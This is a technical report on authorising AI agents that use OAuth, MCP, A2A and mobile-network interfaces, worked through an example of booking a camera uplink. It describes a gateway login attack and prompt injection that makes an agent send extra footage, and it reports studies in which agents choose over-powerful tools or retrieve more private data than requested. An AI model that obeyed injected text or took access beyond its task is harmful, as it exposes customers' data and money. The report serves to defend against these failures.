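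MCP's security guidance describes an attack that succeeds even when the token has the right audience. In the example, it could arise when a gateway connects many customers' agents to the operator and uses one client identifier for all of them.

1. The employee once approved the gateway, and the operator's authorisation server left a cookie in the employee's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a client with the gateway and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
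3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login through the gateway.
4. The operator's server recognises the gateway and the cookie, skips the approval page and issues a code.
5. The gateway finishes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's address, where the attacker redeems it for access in the employee's name.

The remedy is for the gateway to ask the employee to approve each newly registered client before it contacts the operator.

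An audience restriction does not protect against prompt injection either. If text in the analyst's report persuades the repair agent's model to send the next customer's footage as well, the agent uses its own valid token at the service the token was issued for. The restriction limits where the token works but does not show who originated the request. Other defences against this are narrower permissions, human approval for unusual requests, and keeping the model from reading untrusted text while it can act.

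### What MCP and A2A require

MCP has detailed authorisation rules, mostly taken from OAuth. They are optional and cover servers that an agent reaches over the web. A tool that runs on the agent's own machine gets its credentials from the local environment instead.

Under the June and November 2025 versions of the MCP specification, an MCP server publishes metadata that names its authorisation server. The agent's software must state the MCP server's address both when it asks for approval and when it asks for the token, so that the authorisation server can restrict the token to that address. The MCP server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. It must not pass the agent's token on to the services behind it, and it needs a separate token for each one it calls.

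These rules prevent the forwarding described above, but they don't specify how the MCP server should carry the user's identity to the next service. A server can follow all of them and still call its database under one powerful account. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that a deployment may involve several MCP servers, authorisation servers and further services, possibly in different organisations. The July 2026 version addresses this with six refinements to the use of OAuth and OpenID Connect, covering discovery, validation and long-running work.

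A2A leaves more to the companies involved. An agent's card lists the login methods the agent accepts, which can be OAuth, OpenID Connect, mutual TLS or a plain API key. The calling agent obtains its credentials outside the protocol and sends them in standard HTTP headers. The receiving agent must authenticate every request, and it decides what an authenticated caller may do. If it needs further permission during a task, it can put the task into an "authorisation required" state until the caller supplies the permission.

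An A2A message therefore has no standard place for the chain of actors. In the example, the OAuth token identifies the repair agent to the footage agent. If the analysis company accepted API keys instead, the chain would end there. A company that wants a traceable record across both protocols must itself require tokens that carry the chain.

### AIMS and two proposals called AAuth

Most of the methods so far are parts of the AIMS approach, which combines existing standards. Kasselman and colleagues argue that separate new protocols lead to incompatible products and repeat others' work.

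Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026), who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes replacing OAuth for agents. Rosenberg and White's proposal extends OAuth for a much narrower case.

| | AIMS | Hardt's AAuth | Rosenberg and White's AAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Agents that call services in general | Agents that meet new services in other organisations | Support agents that people reach by phone or text |
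| Method | Combines OAuth, WIMSE and related standards | New protocol in which agents sign every request | New OAuth grant based on personal details |
| Who speaks for the user | Usually the service's authorisation server asks the user | A "person server" that the user chooses | The authorisation server matches the details to an account |
| Status in December 2026 | Adopted by an IETF working group | Individual draft, input to OpenID Foundation work | Expired individual draft |

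Hardt mainly objects that OAuth requires a program to register with each authorisation server before it can do anything. The identifier it receives from one server is not valid at any other. This suited a developer who set up a few connections by hand, but an agent may discover a service in the middle of a task. Hardt cites MCP as evidence, since it adopted OAuth and then immediately needed a way for agents to register automatically. Hardt also objects that OAuth's authorisation server always belongs to the side that owns the resource, so nobody in the protocol represents the user.

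In Hardt's AAuth, a person server does this. The "person" can be a company. If the repair agent asked the footage agent for access, the footage agent would return a signed statement of what it requires. The repair agent would take this to the repair company's person server, which would compare it with the job that the employee approved and ask the employee if necessary. In the simplest arrangement, the person server would then issue the token itself, and the two companies would need no prior agreement. The analyst would still have to decide whether to trust a person server it didn't know.

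When the footage agent needs storage on the repair company's behalf, it returns to the repair company's person server and presents the token it received as evidence. In the OAuth version, the analysis company's server decided alone whether to allow this. Hardt's design gives the principal control over every step, but a busy analysis company may not want to ask each customer's server before saving a file. It could save the file under its own account instead, probably without the customer ever knowing.

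Hardt does not require later permissions to be a subset of earlier ones. A flight-booking service, for example, has to charge a card through a payment company, which the traveller's agent could never do itself. The storage token above is similar, since the repair agent never had permission to write to the analyst's storage. A strict subset rule would forbid both. The alternative is to trust a party to judge each step, which in AAuth is the person server.

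Earlier versions of Hardt's draft recorded the chain of actors in the token. Hardt removed the chain because the storage service can already identify its caller and has no relationship with the parties further back, and because the chain would reveal which tools the customer uses. The person server keeps the record instead. This is better for the customer's privacy but leaves the storage company worse off after a leak, because the records the company needs are on a server the customer chose.

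Some of Hardt's objections to OAuth are weaker than they look. Hardt criticises OAuth for using bearer tokens, but OAuth has ways to tie a token to a key, and Hardt recommends one of them for existing OAuth systems. AIMS also lets a client describe itself at a web address and use that address as its identifier, which provides much of what a portable name would.

Hardt's argument is stronger for decisions made during a task. OAuth works best when the user approves access at the start. Kasselman and colleagues concede that asking the user partway through may need additional specification, because the method they recommend assumes the client starts the exchange. They also don't explain how to turn a job into permissions. Hardt's person server keeps a description of the job and a log of what the agent has done, which at least puts the relevant information in one place but also makes the server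 an attractive target for attackers.

### Personal details as a login

Rosenberg and White consider telephone callers, who cannot open a browser and log in. Their agent asks the caller for personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a US social security number, and sends them to the authorisation server. If the details match a customer, the server issues a token limited to that customer. For riskier actions, such as transferring funds, a human employee has to approve a stronger token.

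The design relies on most combinations of details belonging to no customer, so that if the model misrecognises a spoken date of birth, the server finds no match and issues no token. Four digits and about 30,000 possible birth dates give about 300 million combinations. With a million customers, a random wrong combination would match somebody about once in 300 tries. Requiring the right name as well makes an accidental match far less likely.

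This is reasonable protection against a model's mistakes, but it does little against a fraudster who has bought stolen personal data and reads it out correctly. Rosenberg and White warn that the model may have learned famous people's birth dates in training. Their draft also left the details of the token request based on personal data to be filled in. According to the IETF's record, the draft expired in April 2026 without a newer version. The problem remains, since many companies now answer support calls with agents.

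### After the November meeting

The IETF's 127th meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2026, did not choose between these approaches. Flanagan describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups and a separate session, called AUDIT, on delegation and tracing what agents do. AUDIT was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs its own group.

Flanagan worries that the identifiers that make delegation traceable, by showing who authorised an action, could also let different services link a person's activities. Hardt's draft addresses this by giving the person a different identifier at each service. The OAuth example above does so only because the repair company's server was set up to use a pseudonym.

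AIMS is with the WIMSE group at the IETF, and Flanagan reports that Hardt's AAuth has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The two efforts could complement each other, because AAuth lets a service keep its existing OAuth system behind it. For the uplink, the repair company and the operator can use OAuth's authorization code grant today. The footage order can follow the chained example if the analyst's server supports it and the two companies first agree to trust each other's servers.

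## Deciding how much access an agent gets

A token can correctly identify the employee, agent and service and still grant far too much access. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. This principle is hard to apply to an agent because the access it needs changes with each task and sometimes during a task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels: the tools an agent can see, the tool it uses at each step, the arguments it passes, the data it gets back, and the authority it hands to a sub-agent. A tight limit at one level does little if the limit at the next is loose. For example, the repair company's agent might have only one tool, for reserving uplinks, but that tool might accept any of the 200 lines.

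### From a sentence to a permission

The employee asked for "a steady picture from the camera at this afternoon's job". Since Kasselman and colleagues don't cover how to translate such a request, the repair company needs its own procedure. This one would work for the uplink:

1. List the calls. The agent has to look up the job in the company's schedule and place one reservation with the operator. The footage goes to a different service under a separate permission.
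2. Limit the action. The agent may create a reservation but may not change the contract or order a new line.
3. Limit the resource. According to the schedule, the job is at the site with line 117.
4. Limit the amount. The agent may spend 5 euros in total, including any retries.
5. Limit the time. The uplink may run only from 14:00 to 14:30. The agent orders it beforehand, so the token has to work earlier and can expire at 14:00.
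6. Limit the number of uses. One successful reservation is enough. If the 5 euros applied to each reservation and nothing limited their number, an agent stuck in a loop could book ten times and spend 50 euros.

Ordinary code should fill in as many of these values as possible from records the company trusts. The schedule supplies the line and the time, and company policy supplies the price limit, so the model only has to identify the job. Injected text might then lead the model to the wrong job, but it could not raise the price limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Conseca, a system that also derives its rules from context marked as trusted. Another system, DRIFT, limits the calls and their parameters but can revise those limits during the task. This helps when plans change, but it may give injected text another chance to influence the limits.

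If the job recurs, the company can remove one permission at a time and run the job again in a test environment. *Aletheia* (2026) uses this method on coding agents. If the finished program still passes its tests, the agent did not need the permission.

### Counting line-minutes

A rough measure of exposure is the number of lines multiplied by the minutes the agent may reserve on each:

```
all lines for an hour:        200 × 60 = 12,000 line-minutes
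one line for half an hour:      1 × 30 =     30 line-minutes
```

The narrow permission exposes 400 times less. Most of the reduction comes from naming the line, which alone would cut the figure from 12,000 to 60, whereas halving the time alone would cut it only to 6,000. If the operator can enforce only one of these limits, the repair company should ask for the limit on the line.

Measured in line-minutes, access to a camera in a warehouse scores the same as access to one in a bedroom. The score also doesn't account for the price, the kind of action, the number of orders or the likelihood of misuse. Thirty lines for one minute score the same as one line for 30 minutes, although the first permission affects 30 sites. Line-minutes are useful for comparing two versions of the same permission, but not as a general risk score.

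Other measures have similar limits. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had no single smallest permission, because at least two would do the job and each allowed something the other didn't. The share for Google was 3.2%. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about altered data or leaked data. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

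### Ways to write the limits

The operator could define an OAuth scope called `uplink.reserve`. Most OAuth systems can handle this, but the scope would let an agent reserve any line at any time and price. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with bank transfers, where a scope covers making a transfer but not the amount or the recipient. More specific scopes would be impractical because the operator would need one for every combination of line, time and price.

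RFC 9396, a finished OAuth standard for detailed authorisation requests, replaces the label with a structured description. The uplink permission could look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "uplink_reservation",
  "locations": ["https://reserve.operator.example"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "camera-117",
  "start": "2026-12-07T14:00+01:00",
  "end": "2026-12-07T14:30+01:00",
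  "max_total_eur": 5,
  "max_uses": 1
}]
```

The standard defines the first four fields. The operator has to define the others and write the code that checks them, including a counter for `max_uses` that all its servers share.

Liu and colleagues propose putting a rule in this structure, written in the policy language Rego. Their example lets an agent add an item to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50. The service checks each request against the rule. Such rules can express conditions that the operator never planned for, but the authorisation server has to vet what the agent submits. In their draft, the service also answers a failed request by describing the permission it requires, so the agent does not have to work out which permission to request. A dishonest service could ask for too much, so the repair company should cap what its agent may request.

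A role-based policy attaches permissions to a role, so every agent with the role "field video" might be able to reserve any of the company's lines. An attribute-based policy uses facts about the agent, the line and the time. It could allow a reservation only if the line's address matches a job scheduled for that hour. One such rule covers all future jobs, but the operator does not have the repair company's schedule, so the company would have to apply the rule itself before sending the request.

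Some tokens let the holder add limits but never remove them. Macaroons, a format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with HMAC, a digest that only someone with the right key can compute. The operator gives the repair company a broad token, and the company's own software adds the conditions:

```
sig0 = HMAC(operator's secret key, token number)
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "action = create")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "line = camera-117")
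sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "start >= 7 Dec 14:00, end <= 7 Dec 14:30")
sig4 = HMAC(sig3, "total price <= 5 EUR")
sig5 = HMAC(sig4, "uses <= 1")
```

The agent receives the token number, the five conditions and `sig5`. To remove the price limit it would need `sig3`, which it cannot work out from `sig5`. The operator has the secret key, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check each condition.

| Format | Can it limit the uplink to one line, half an hour and 5 euros? | Who can narrow it | Main drawback |
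|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | No | The authorisation server | Covers far more than the task |
| RFC 9396 request | Yes | The authorisation server | The operator must define and check the fields |
| Role-based policy | Only with a special role for the job | An administrator | Gives the same rights for every task |
| Attribute-based policy | Yes, with the right data | An administrator | Needs current facts from both companies |
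| Macaroon | Yes | Any holder | Works for anyone who copies it, unless a condition ties it to a key |

Macaroons are convenient when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, because the agent can narrow the token's permissions without contacting the operator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that permissions shrink at every such handover. That rule is sensible within the repair company, but it would prohibit the analyst's storage token.

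### Letting software choose the permission

Employees will not write out these fields for every job, so several research groups have tried to automate the choice. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits a list of planned calls, and an ordinary optimisation program finds the set of OAuth scopes that covers them while allowing as few other operations as possible. The user then approves the set. This added 1% to 6% to the running time. Among language models given the same job, proprietary ones found the minimal set in 70% to 83% of cases and open ones in 20% to 34%. The proprietary models usually erred by granting too much. However, if injected text has changed the agent's plan, the optimisation program finds the smallest set of scopes for the wrong plan, and the user has to notice the problem when asked to approve it.

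*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that predicts which permissions an agent needs from the text of its task, before the agent starts. The data were 600 office tasks at an invented company with 15 possible permissions. Compared with giving every agent all 15, limits by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding a small language model trained for the purpose raised this to 84.4%. But in 23% of the test tasks, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that this figure must be below 10% for real use, and no setting met that requirement. The 84.4% also somewhat overstates the benefit because it counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed.

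*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces a test of 120 terminal tasks in which models write the rules for reading, writing and executing files. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that the task required and also granted access that it didn't require. Telling a model to be stricter would probably reduce unnecessary access but also make the model withhold more of the access it needs.

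Sharma and colleagues leave the decision to the services. Each service receives the user's task and uses its own language model to work out which call to expect. If the task is "pay a quarter of my balance", the expected amount is a formula, and the bank that holds the account signs the balance used in it. If the balance is 400 dollars, the paying bank accepts a payment of 100 dollars and asks the user about a payment of 101. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

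Those results assume that tasks are unambiguous and that the services' models translate them correctly. "A steady picture from the camera at this afternoon's job" is ambiguous, and the operator cannot know which job the employee means. The repair company would first have to turn the request into an exact order, which it could then write as an RFC 9396 request. The method is more useful when an amount depends on something nobody knows at the time of approval.

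Models do better when they choose from a list. Xu gave six models lists of sufficient permission sets, some minimal and some larger, and the models picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four risk measures. The repair company could have ordinary code produce the list and show a person the differences between the options when they matter.

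### Excess access in practice

Zhu and colleagues found six over-broad configurations among the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations when 32 would have covered its tools. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although the interface advertised only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector was described as read-only but had an optional permission to modify and delete files. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web also request unnecessary scopes.

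*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. A common older type of token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change data, and covers all of the user's repositories.

Agents also tend to pick powerful tools when weaker ones would do. Parkinson and colleagues report that six of the eleven models tested in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) did this in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The problem grew after a tool failed, because many agents then quickly turned to broader ones. *FORTIS* (2026) found that when a request has several targets, a model may choose a tool that covers everything instead of using a narrow tool several times. If an employee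 asks for three cameras, the agent might therefore request all 200 lines.

Vague requests also make agents collect more data. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in eight areas involving private data, and all seven retrieved more than the request authorised. The specificity of the request predicted the excess better than anything else they measured. A self-check removed less than half of the excess (43%). These habits do less harm when a service enforces a narrow permission, because the operator would refuse access to the extra lines.

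### When a person should approve

Requiring approval makes most sense when an action is expensive, hard to undo or outside what the company has already allowed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and permissions that change with the risk in areas such as healthcare. The repair company could let its agent reserve uplinks costing up to 5 euros each for scheduled jobs without asking. It could require approval for higher spending and before the agent sends footage to a new analyst.

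If the operator's authorisation server wants the employee to confirm a request, the agent can use CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID standard for approval on a separate device:

1. The agent asks the server for the permission and identifies the employee who should approve it.
2. The server returns a request number to the agent and sends a notification to the employee's phone.
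3. The employee opens the authenticator app, checks the line, time and price, and approves or refuses.
4. The agent asks the server for the result at intervals. If the employee has approved, the server issues the token.

The agent cannot approve its own request, because the notification goes to a device it does not control. But the server must show the details of the order, because a message that says only "Allow access?" gives the employee nothing to check.

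A click in the agent's own window does not offer this protection, because the agent's code controls the window. Compromised code could display 5 euros and request 500, or report a click that never happened, and the operator could not tell. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid agents from treating such a click as sufficient authorisation, and require a grant from the authorisation server. The window is still useful for catching misunderstandings before the agent sends anything.

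For later disputes, Liu and colleagues propose that the authorisation server sign a record of what it displayed and how the user confirmed it.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue.

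A controlled experiment is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about the work rather than safety, but the difference suggests that the employee should approve a whole job once instead of every call. About half of active command-line users had also written a rule that allows shell commands without asking, and many of these rules allow almost anything.

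An automatic checker is the main alternative. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. However, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites a test by Ji and colleagues in which one product's automatic mode approved most of the actions that went beyond the task. According to the paper's title, a checker does better when it is given the authorised scope explicitly, so the written uplink permission would help here too.

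*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) suggests predicting what a user would allow, then acting on the prediction if it is confident and asking the user if it is not. It also found that users grant less access after an agent has made a mistake, so a prediction based on earlier choices may be out of date.

### When the permission is too narrow

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strict limits affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Under the strictest policy, which restricted network access, files and system privileges, every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. The share of tasks solved fell most for Claude Sonnet 5, by 18.3 percentage points. It fell by only 7.1 points for Grok 4.5, but that agent's cost per task rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks were impossible under the policy.

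The additional failures were mostly timeouts and wrong answers; agents seldom stopped early. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so each one looked like an ordinary error to them. A clear refusal that names the missing permission would probably save some wasted effort. The policy was also the same for every task, and permissions fitted to each task should cause fewer failures.

An agent can request its permissions in advance or as it goes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that older systems use both approaches. Phone apps declare their permissions beforehand, while the Unix command `sudo` gives a user extra rights for a particular task. Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, favour asking in advance. Their agent combines the scopes for all steps and asks the user once for each authorisation server,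 which means fewer prompts and prevents the job from failing halfway.

Jia and Peng acknowledge two drawbacks to this. The agent keeps its rights from the first step until the last, and the user may approve a long list without understanding it. They suggest exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and grouping the list by step. Their draft expired in August 2026. MCP instead recommends that the agent start with little access and request more when it needs it. A mixture of the two approaches works best in the example, because the company knows everything about the uplink beforehand but cannot name the recipient of the footage until it has chosen an analyst.

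An agent may need further permission only because an earlier call succeeded. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with calls that return something new that no existing permission mentions. For example, when the operator confirms the uplink, it creates a reservation with its own number. The agent may then need to cancel that reservation if the job finishes early, or extend it if the job runs until 14:45. The company could allow cancellation from the start, but an extension costs money and should need a new permission.

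Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course for needs that nobody can list in advance. The agent starts with a small set of rights and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and the agent sees the prices when it plans. As an illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination:

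```
multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)
```

One such combination is access to untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two. The system refuses to grant the third at any price. Returning a right does not lower the count, because the model may still retain what it read.

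An agent that has opened the customer's footage and sent it to the analyst already has two of the three, and the analyst's report, which is untrusted input, would be the third. The agent could not read the report in the same session, so the repair company would have to start a new one without the footage. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and a model might ignore the prices, but the refusals would still work because the system that issues the credentials enforces them.

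## Admitting agents to a mobile operator's network

The repair company has now written a permission limited to one camera line, half an hour and 5 euros. To carry out the order, the mobile operator must reserve radio capacity that everyone near the camera shares. An agent that reserves too much wastes its owner's money and also slows other people's connections. Operators therefore let outside software reach their networks only through a few controlled entry points.

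3GPP designed the 5G entry points for ordinary programs, and an agent can use them the same way. For 6G, 3GPP is studying whether agents need anything more.

### The parts of the network

The camera on line 117 is the device, called "user equipment" in 3GPP's documents, and its SIM identifies the subscription. The camera connects by radio to a base station, which connects to the core network, a group of programs called network functions. These authenticate subscribers, set up data connections, assign priorities and record usage for billing. The network separates control signalling, such as a request to set up a connection, from user data, such as the video.

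Network functions find one another through the Network Repository Function (NRF), the core's internal registry, where each function registers its type, address and services. The NRF also issues the access tokens that functions present to one another.

The repair company's agent runs on a server, so the network treats it as an application function, 3GPP's term for software that sends requests to the core network on an application's behalf. The operator classes each application function as trusted or untrusted. Trusted ones may contact some core functions directly, but untrusted ones must use the Network Exposure Function (NEF), a gateway that checks requests and hides the core's internal details. An outside company's agent will normally count as untrusted, even if the company is a good customer.

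The Common API Framework (CAPIF) handles the tasks that all these interfaces share: admitting new callers, authenticating them, listing the interfaces they may use, issuing tokens and logging calls. The operator runs a central CAPIF server, which the NEF can use for these tasks.

### The uplink request in CAPIF

1. **Onboarding.** The operator gives the repair company the CAPIF server's address and an enrolment token. The agent's code sends the token and its public key to the server, which returns an identifier and a certificate for that key.
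2. **Authentication.** From then on, the agent connects to the server by mutual TLS, using this certificate.
3. **Discovery.** The agent asks which interfaces exist. The server applies the operator's policy and returns only the descriptions that this caller may see, with their addresses and versions.
4. **Authorisation.** The agent requests an access token for the interface that changes connection quality. The server checks that the agent may use it and issues a token with an expiry time.
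5. **Call.** The agent sends its order to the NEF with the token. The NEF checks both and passes the order to the core's policy function, which works out how to treat the traffic. Another function then instructs the base station, which can still refuse if it has no capacity left.

The weak point for the repair company is step 4. A standard CAPIF scope looks like this, with an invented name for the gateway:

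```
3gpp#nef-01:3gpp-as-session-with-qos
```

It specifies a gateway and an interface but no line, time or price. The operator has to check its own records to confirm that line 117 belongs to the repair company, and it needs separate rules for the limits on time and price.

CAPIF also identifies only the onboarded program, so agents that share a program are as hard to tell apart as agents that share an OAuth client identifier. The company can onboard each agent separately, but this is hardly practical for agents that exist for seconds.

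CAPIF originally authorised the calling program without asking the subscriber whose connection would change. In Release 18 of its standards, 3GPP added a way to obtain the subscriber's permission. This step makes little difference to the uplink, because the repair company owns both the agent and the line. It matters more when an agent requests a change to the connection of a private customer's phone.

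Timing is another difficulty. The NEF's ordinary quality request takes effect immediately, but the company wants it to take effect at 14:00. *AI in 6G network* (Xin and Kim) describes a Release 18 feature that is closer to what the company needs. An application gives the network a time window and the quality it needs, and the network prepares the resources in advance. 3GPP built this feature for moving AI data such as models, so an operator may not offer it for live video.

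### Commercial interfaces that agents can use now

An agent that serves customers of several operators would need to join each operator's CAPIF system and use some of the core network's terminology. CAMARA, an open-source project at the Linux Foundation, defines simpler interfaces that operators can put in front of the NEF. They include device location, a check for a recently swapped SIM, and Quality on Demand, which requests better treatment for one device's traffic. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, started its Open Gateway initiative in 2023 to get operators to sell access to these interfaces.

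A Quality on Demand order for the camera could look like this, with invented values:

```
POST /quality-on-demand/v1/sessions

{
  "device": { "phoneNumber": "+49301234567" },
  "applicationServer": { "ipv4Address": "198.51.100.20" },
  "qosProfile": "VIDEO_UPLINK",
  "duration": 1800
}
```

The profile is a set of targets that the operator has defined, such as a minimum upload speed. The duration is 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. The operator returns a session number, which the agent can use later to end or extend the session.

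The request has no field for a start time, so the agent has to send it at about 14:00 and may learn only then that the cell is full. CAMARA has a separate interface for booking ahead, but it is newer and fewer operators are likely to offer it. The request also has no field for a price, so the 5-euro limit has to be in the contract with the operator or in the repair company's own code.

CAMARA uses OAuth and OpenID Connect for access. The scope `quality-on-demand:sessions:create` is as broad as the `uplink.reserve` scope in the previous section, but CAMARA's rules for phone numbers are more helpful. If the agent obtained its token through a subscriber's login or approval, the token identifies the line and the agent must leave the number out of the request, so injected text cannot redirect the order to another line. If the agent authenticated only as itself, it must supply the number, and the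 operator must check that the company may order for that line.

Many developers buy these interfaces through an aggregator, which has contracts with several operators. This saves work, but it may hide the individual agents from the operator. The repair company has all 200 lines at one operator, so it is better off with a direct connection.

None of this requires the operator to know that the caller is an AI agent. The company can wrap the interface as an MCP tool in which ordinary code fills in the line, profile and duration. The tool can request better treatment but can't guarantee it, since a camera in a cellar may have no usable signal.

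### What the 6G requirements ask for

3GPP approved its first 6G study, technical report TR 22.870, at meetings in Fukuoka in March 2026 (TelecomTV, *3GPP*). *6G Progress Report* (Kheirkhah, 2026), written for the GSMA, puts the number of use cases in the 585-page study at 212. A technical report is not binding, but it gives the groups that design the network a list of uses to make possible.

The February draft of its AI requirements, 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026), contains ten on applications such as third-party AI agents. Four of them cover most of what this report has dealt with so far:

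- An authorised agent can register with the network and update its details, including its capabilities and the users it may serve.
- The network can link the agent to a subscriber, permanently or for a limited time.
- The network can authenticate an agent that requests a service and decide whether to allow the request.
- An authorised agent can discover other registered agents through the network.

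For the uplink, the network could link the repair company's agent to line 117 until 14:30. That would be tidier than a standing link to all 200 lines.

All four requirements are subject to the operator's policy, regulation and the subscriber's permission. An operator could therefore refuse every outside agent and still comply. A subscriber can withhold permission but cannot make the operator admit an agent. A further requirement, on giving agents information about network performance, does not mention the subscriber's permission. This is reasonable for data about a whole area but less so for data about one person's connection.

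The draft also lets agents and other callers express a request as an "intent", which gives the goal and its limits but leaves the method open. The repair agent could ask for a steady picture from line 117 between 14:00 and 14:30 for at most 5 euros, without choosing a quality profile. The draft requires the network to be able to provide a service at a given time or place in response to such a request. This would suit the uplink better than Quality on Demand does. However, the operator would decide what "steady" means, and it earns more from a generous interpretation. The draft allows the network to negotiate with the user, so the agent's owner could ask to see the price first.

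The February wording is not safe to build on. *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026) places the consolidated AI requirements in clause 14.2 of the finished report. The February draft had them in clause 14.1.8, so the editors have at least rearranged the text since. The binding requirements will be in a separate specification, TS 22.270. In July its working draft listed six functional requirements in the relevant clause, and 3GPP was still discussing changes.

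### Naming an agent on a phone

A second study, TR 23.801-01, compares ways to build the 6G network and partly concerns agents on devices, such as an assistant on a technician's phone. Xin and Kim report that some operators see a business opportunity in connecting such agents, because existing 5G methods for direct contact between devices work only at short range or within a fixed group. They add that these agents are hard to identify, since an agent's identifying details may change while a phone's stay the same. One phone may also hold several agents from different companies, and the user can replace any of them.

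3GPP's *KI#19* (2026), a working text from February, describes two ways for the network to assign an identifier to an agent. In one, the agent requests the identifier through the phone's control signalling, and the network can link it to the phone's own identity, so the operator knows which subscription is responsible. In the other, an application server requests the identifier for the agent. This suits a company that manages thousands of agents, but the operator has to rely on that company to say which agent is on which phone.

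Not every proposal has the network assign identifiers. Shuang and Menghan describe a permanent identifier that an agent may already have when it first connects and that the network can match to one used by an outside application. An agent could also make its own identifier from a key pair, as with decentralised identifiers, but the operator would still have to find out who pays.

Matching looks best for the repair company because its agents already have SPIFFE identifiers, so the same name could appear in both the company's logs and the operator's. An identifier assigned by the operator would probably be of little use on another network or the office Wi-Fi.

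### Registration by signalling or by data

An agent on a phone could register with the network through control signalling. The phone already has a protected signalling connection based on its SIM, so the network could tie the registration to an authenticated subscriber. The network could also apply the operator's rules before the agent exchanges any data. However, phones and core networks would need new signalling procedures, which manufacturers take years to introduce.

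The alternative is to send the registration as ordinary data to a server that the operator controls. The core network doesn't need to interpret the messages, so this also works over 5G, and developers can change the format without waiting for new phones. But the server must itself determine which subscriber the agent belongs to.

Most proposals favour a role for the core network. Kheirkhah's overview of the April meeting lists 52 contributions under the option in which the core network manages registration and four under the option in which an application server does. Two contributions appear under both. These figures count company submissions, so they don't measure technical merit, and equipment makers have an interest in new core functions. Some versions of the first option also allow registration by data, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

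Registration by data is the more practical choice for an operator that wants to serve agents soon. The case for signalling is stronger where the network itself must act on the registration, for instance to set up a group of robots with a shared priority.

### Where to translate an agent's request

The repair company's agent runs on a server, so a different part of the study applies to it. Core functions exchange messages in 3GPP's own formats, while agents increasingly use MCP or A2A. The February working text proposes a function to translate between the two. If the operator chooses MCP, this function acts as an MCP server and offers the network's capabilities as tools. A single tool for reserving an uplink could check the line, choose a quality profile and place the order, which would otherwise take several calls.

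| Place for the translation | Reason to choose it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The NEF | The gateway already checks outside requests | The gateway must keep up with changing agent protocols |
| The application function | The operator can keep its existing interfaces | Each application's supplier may translate differently |
| A new function in the core | It can specialise in agents and handle intents | The operator has another exposed component to secure |

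A fourth proposal puts a proxy in a separate AI section of the network. The proxy authenticates outside agents, keeps a catalogue of their skills and records which of the operator's own agents each may contact. It resembles the registries in earlier sections, except that only the operator decides which agents to admit.

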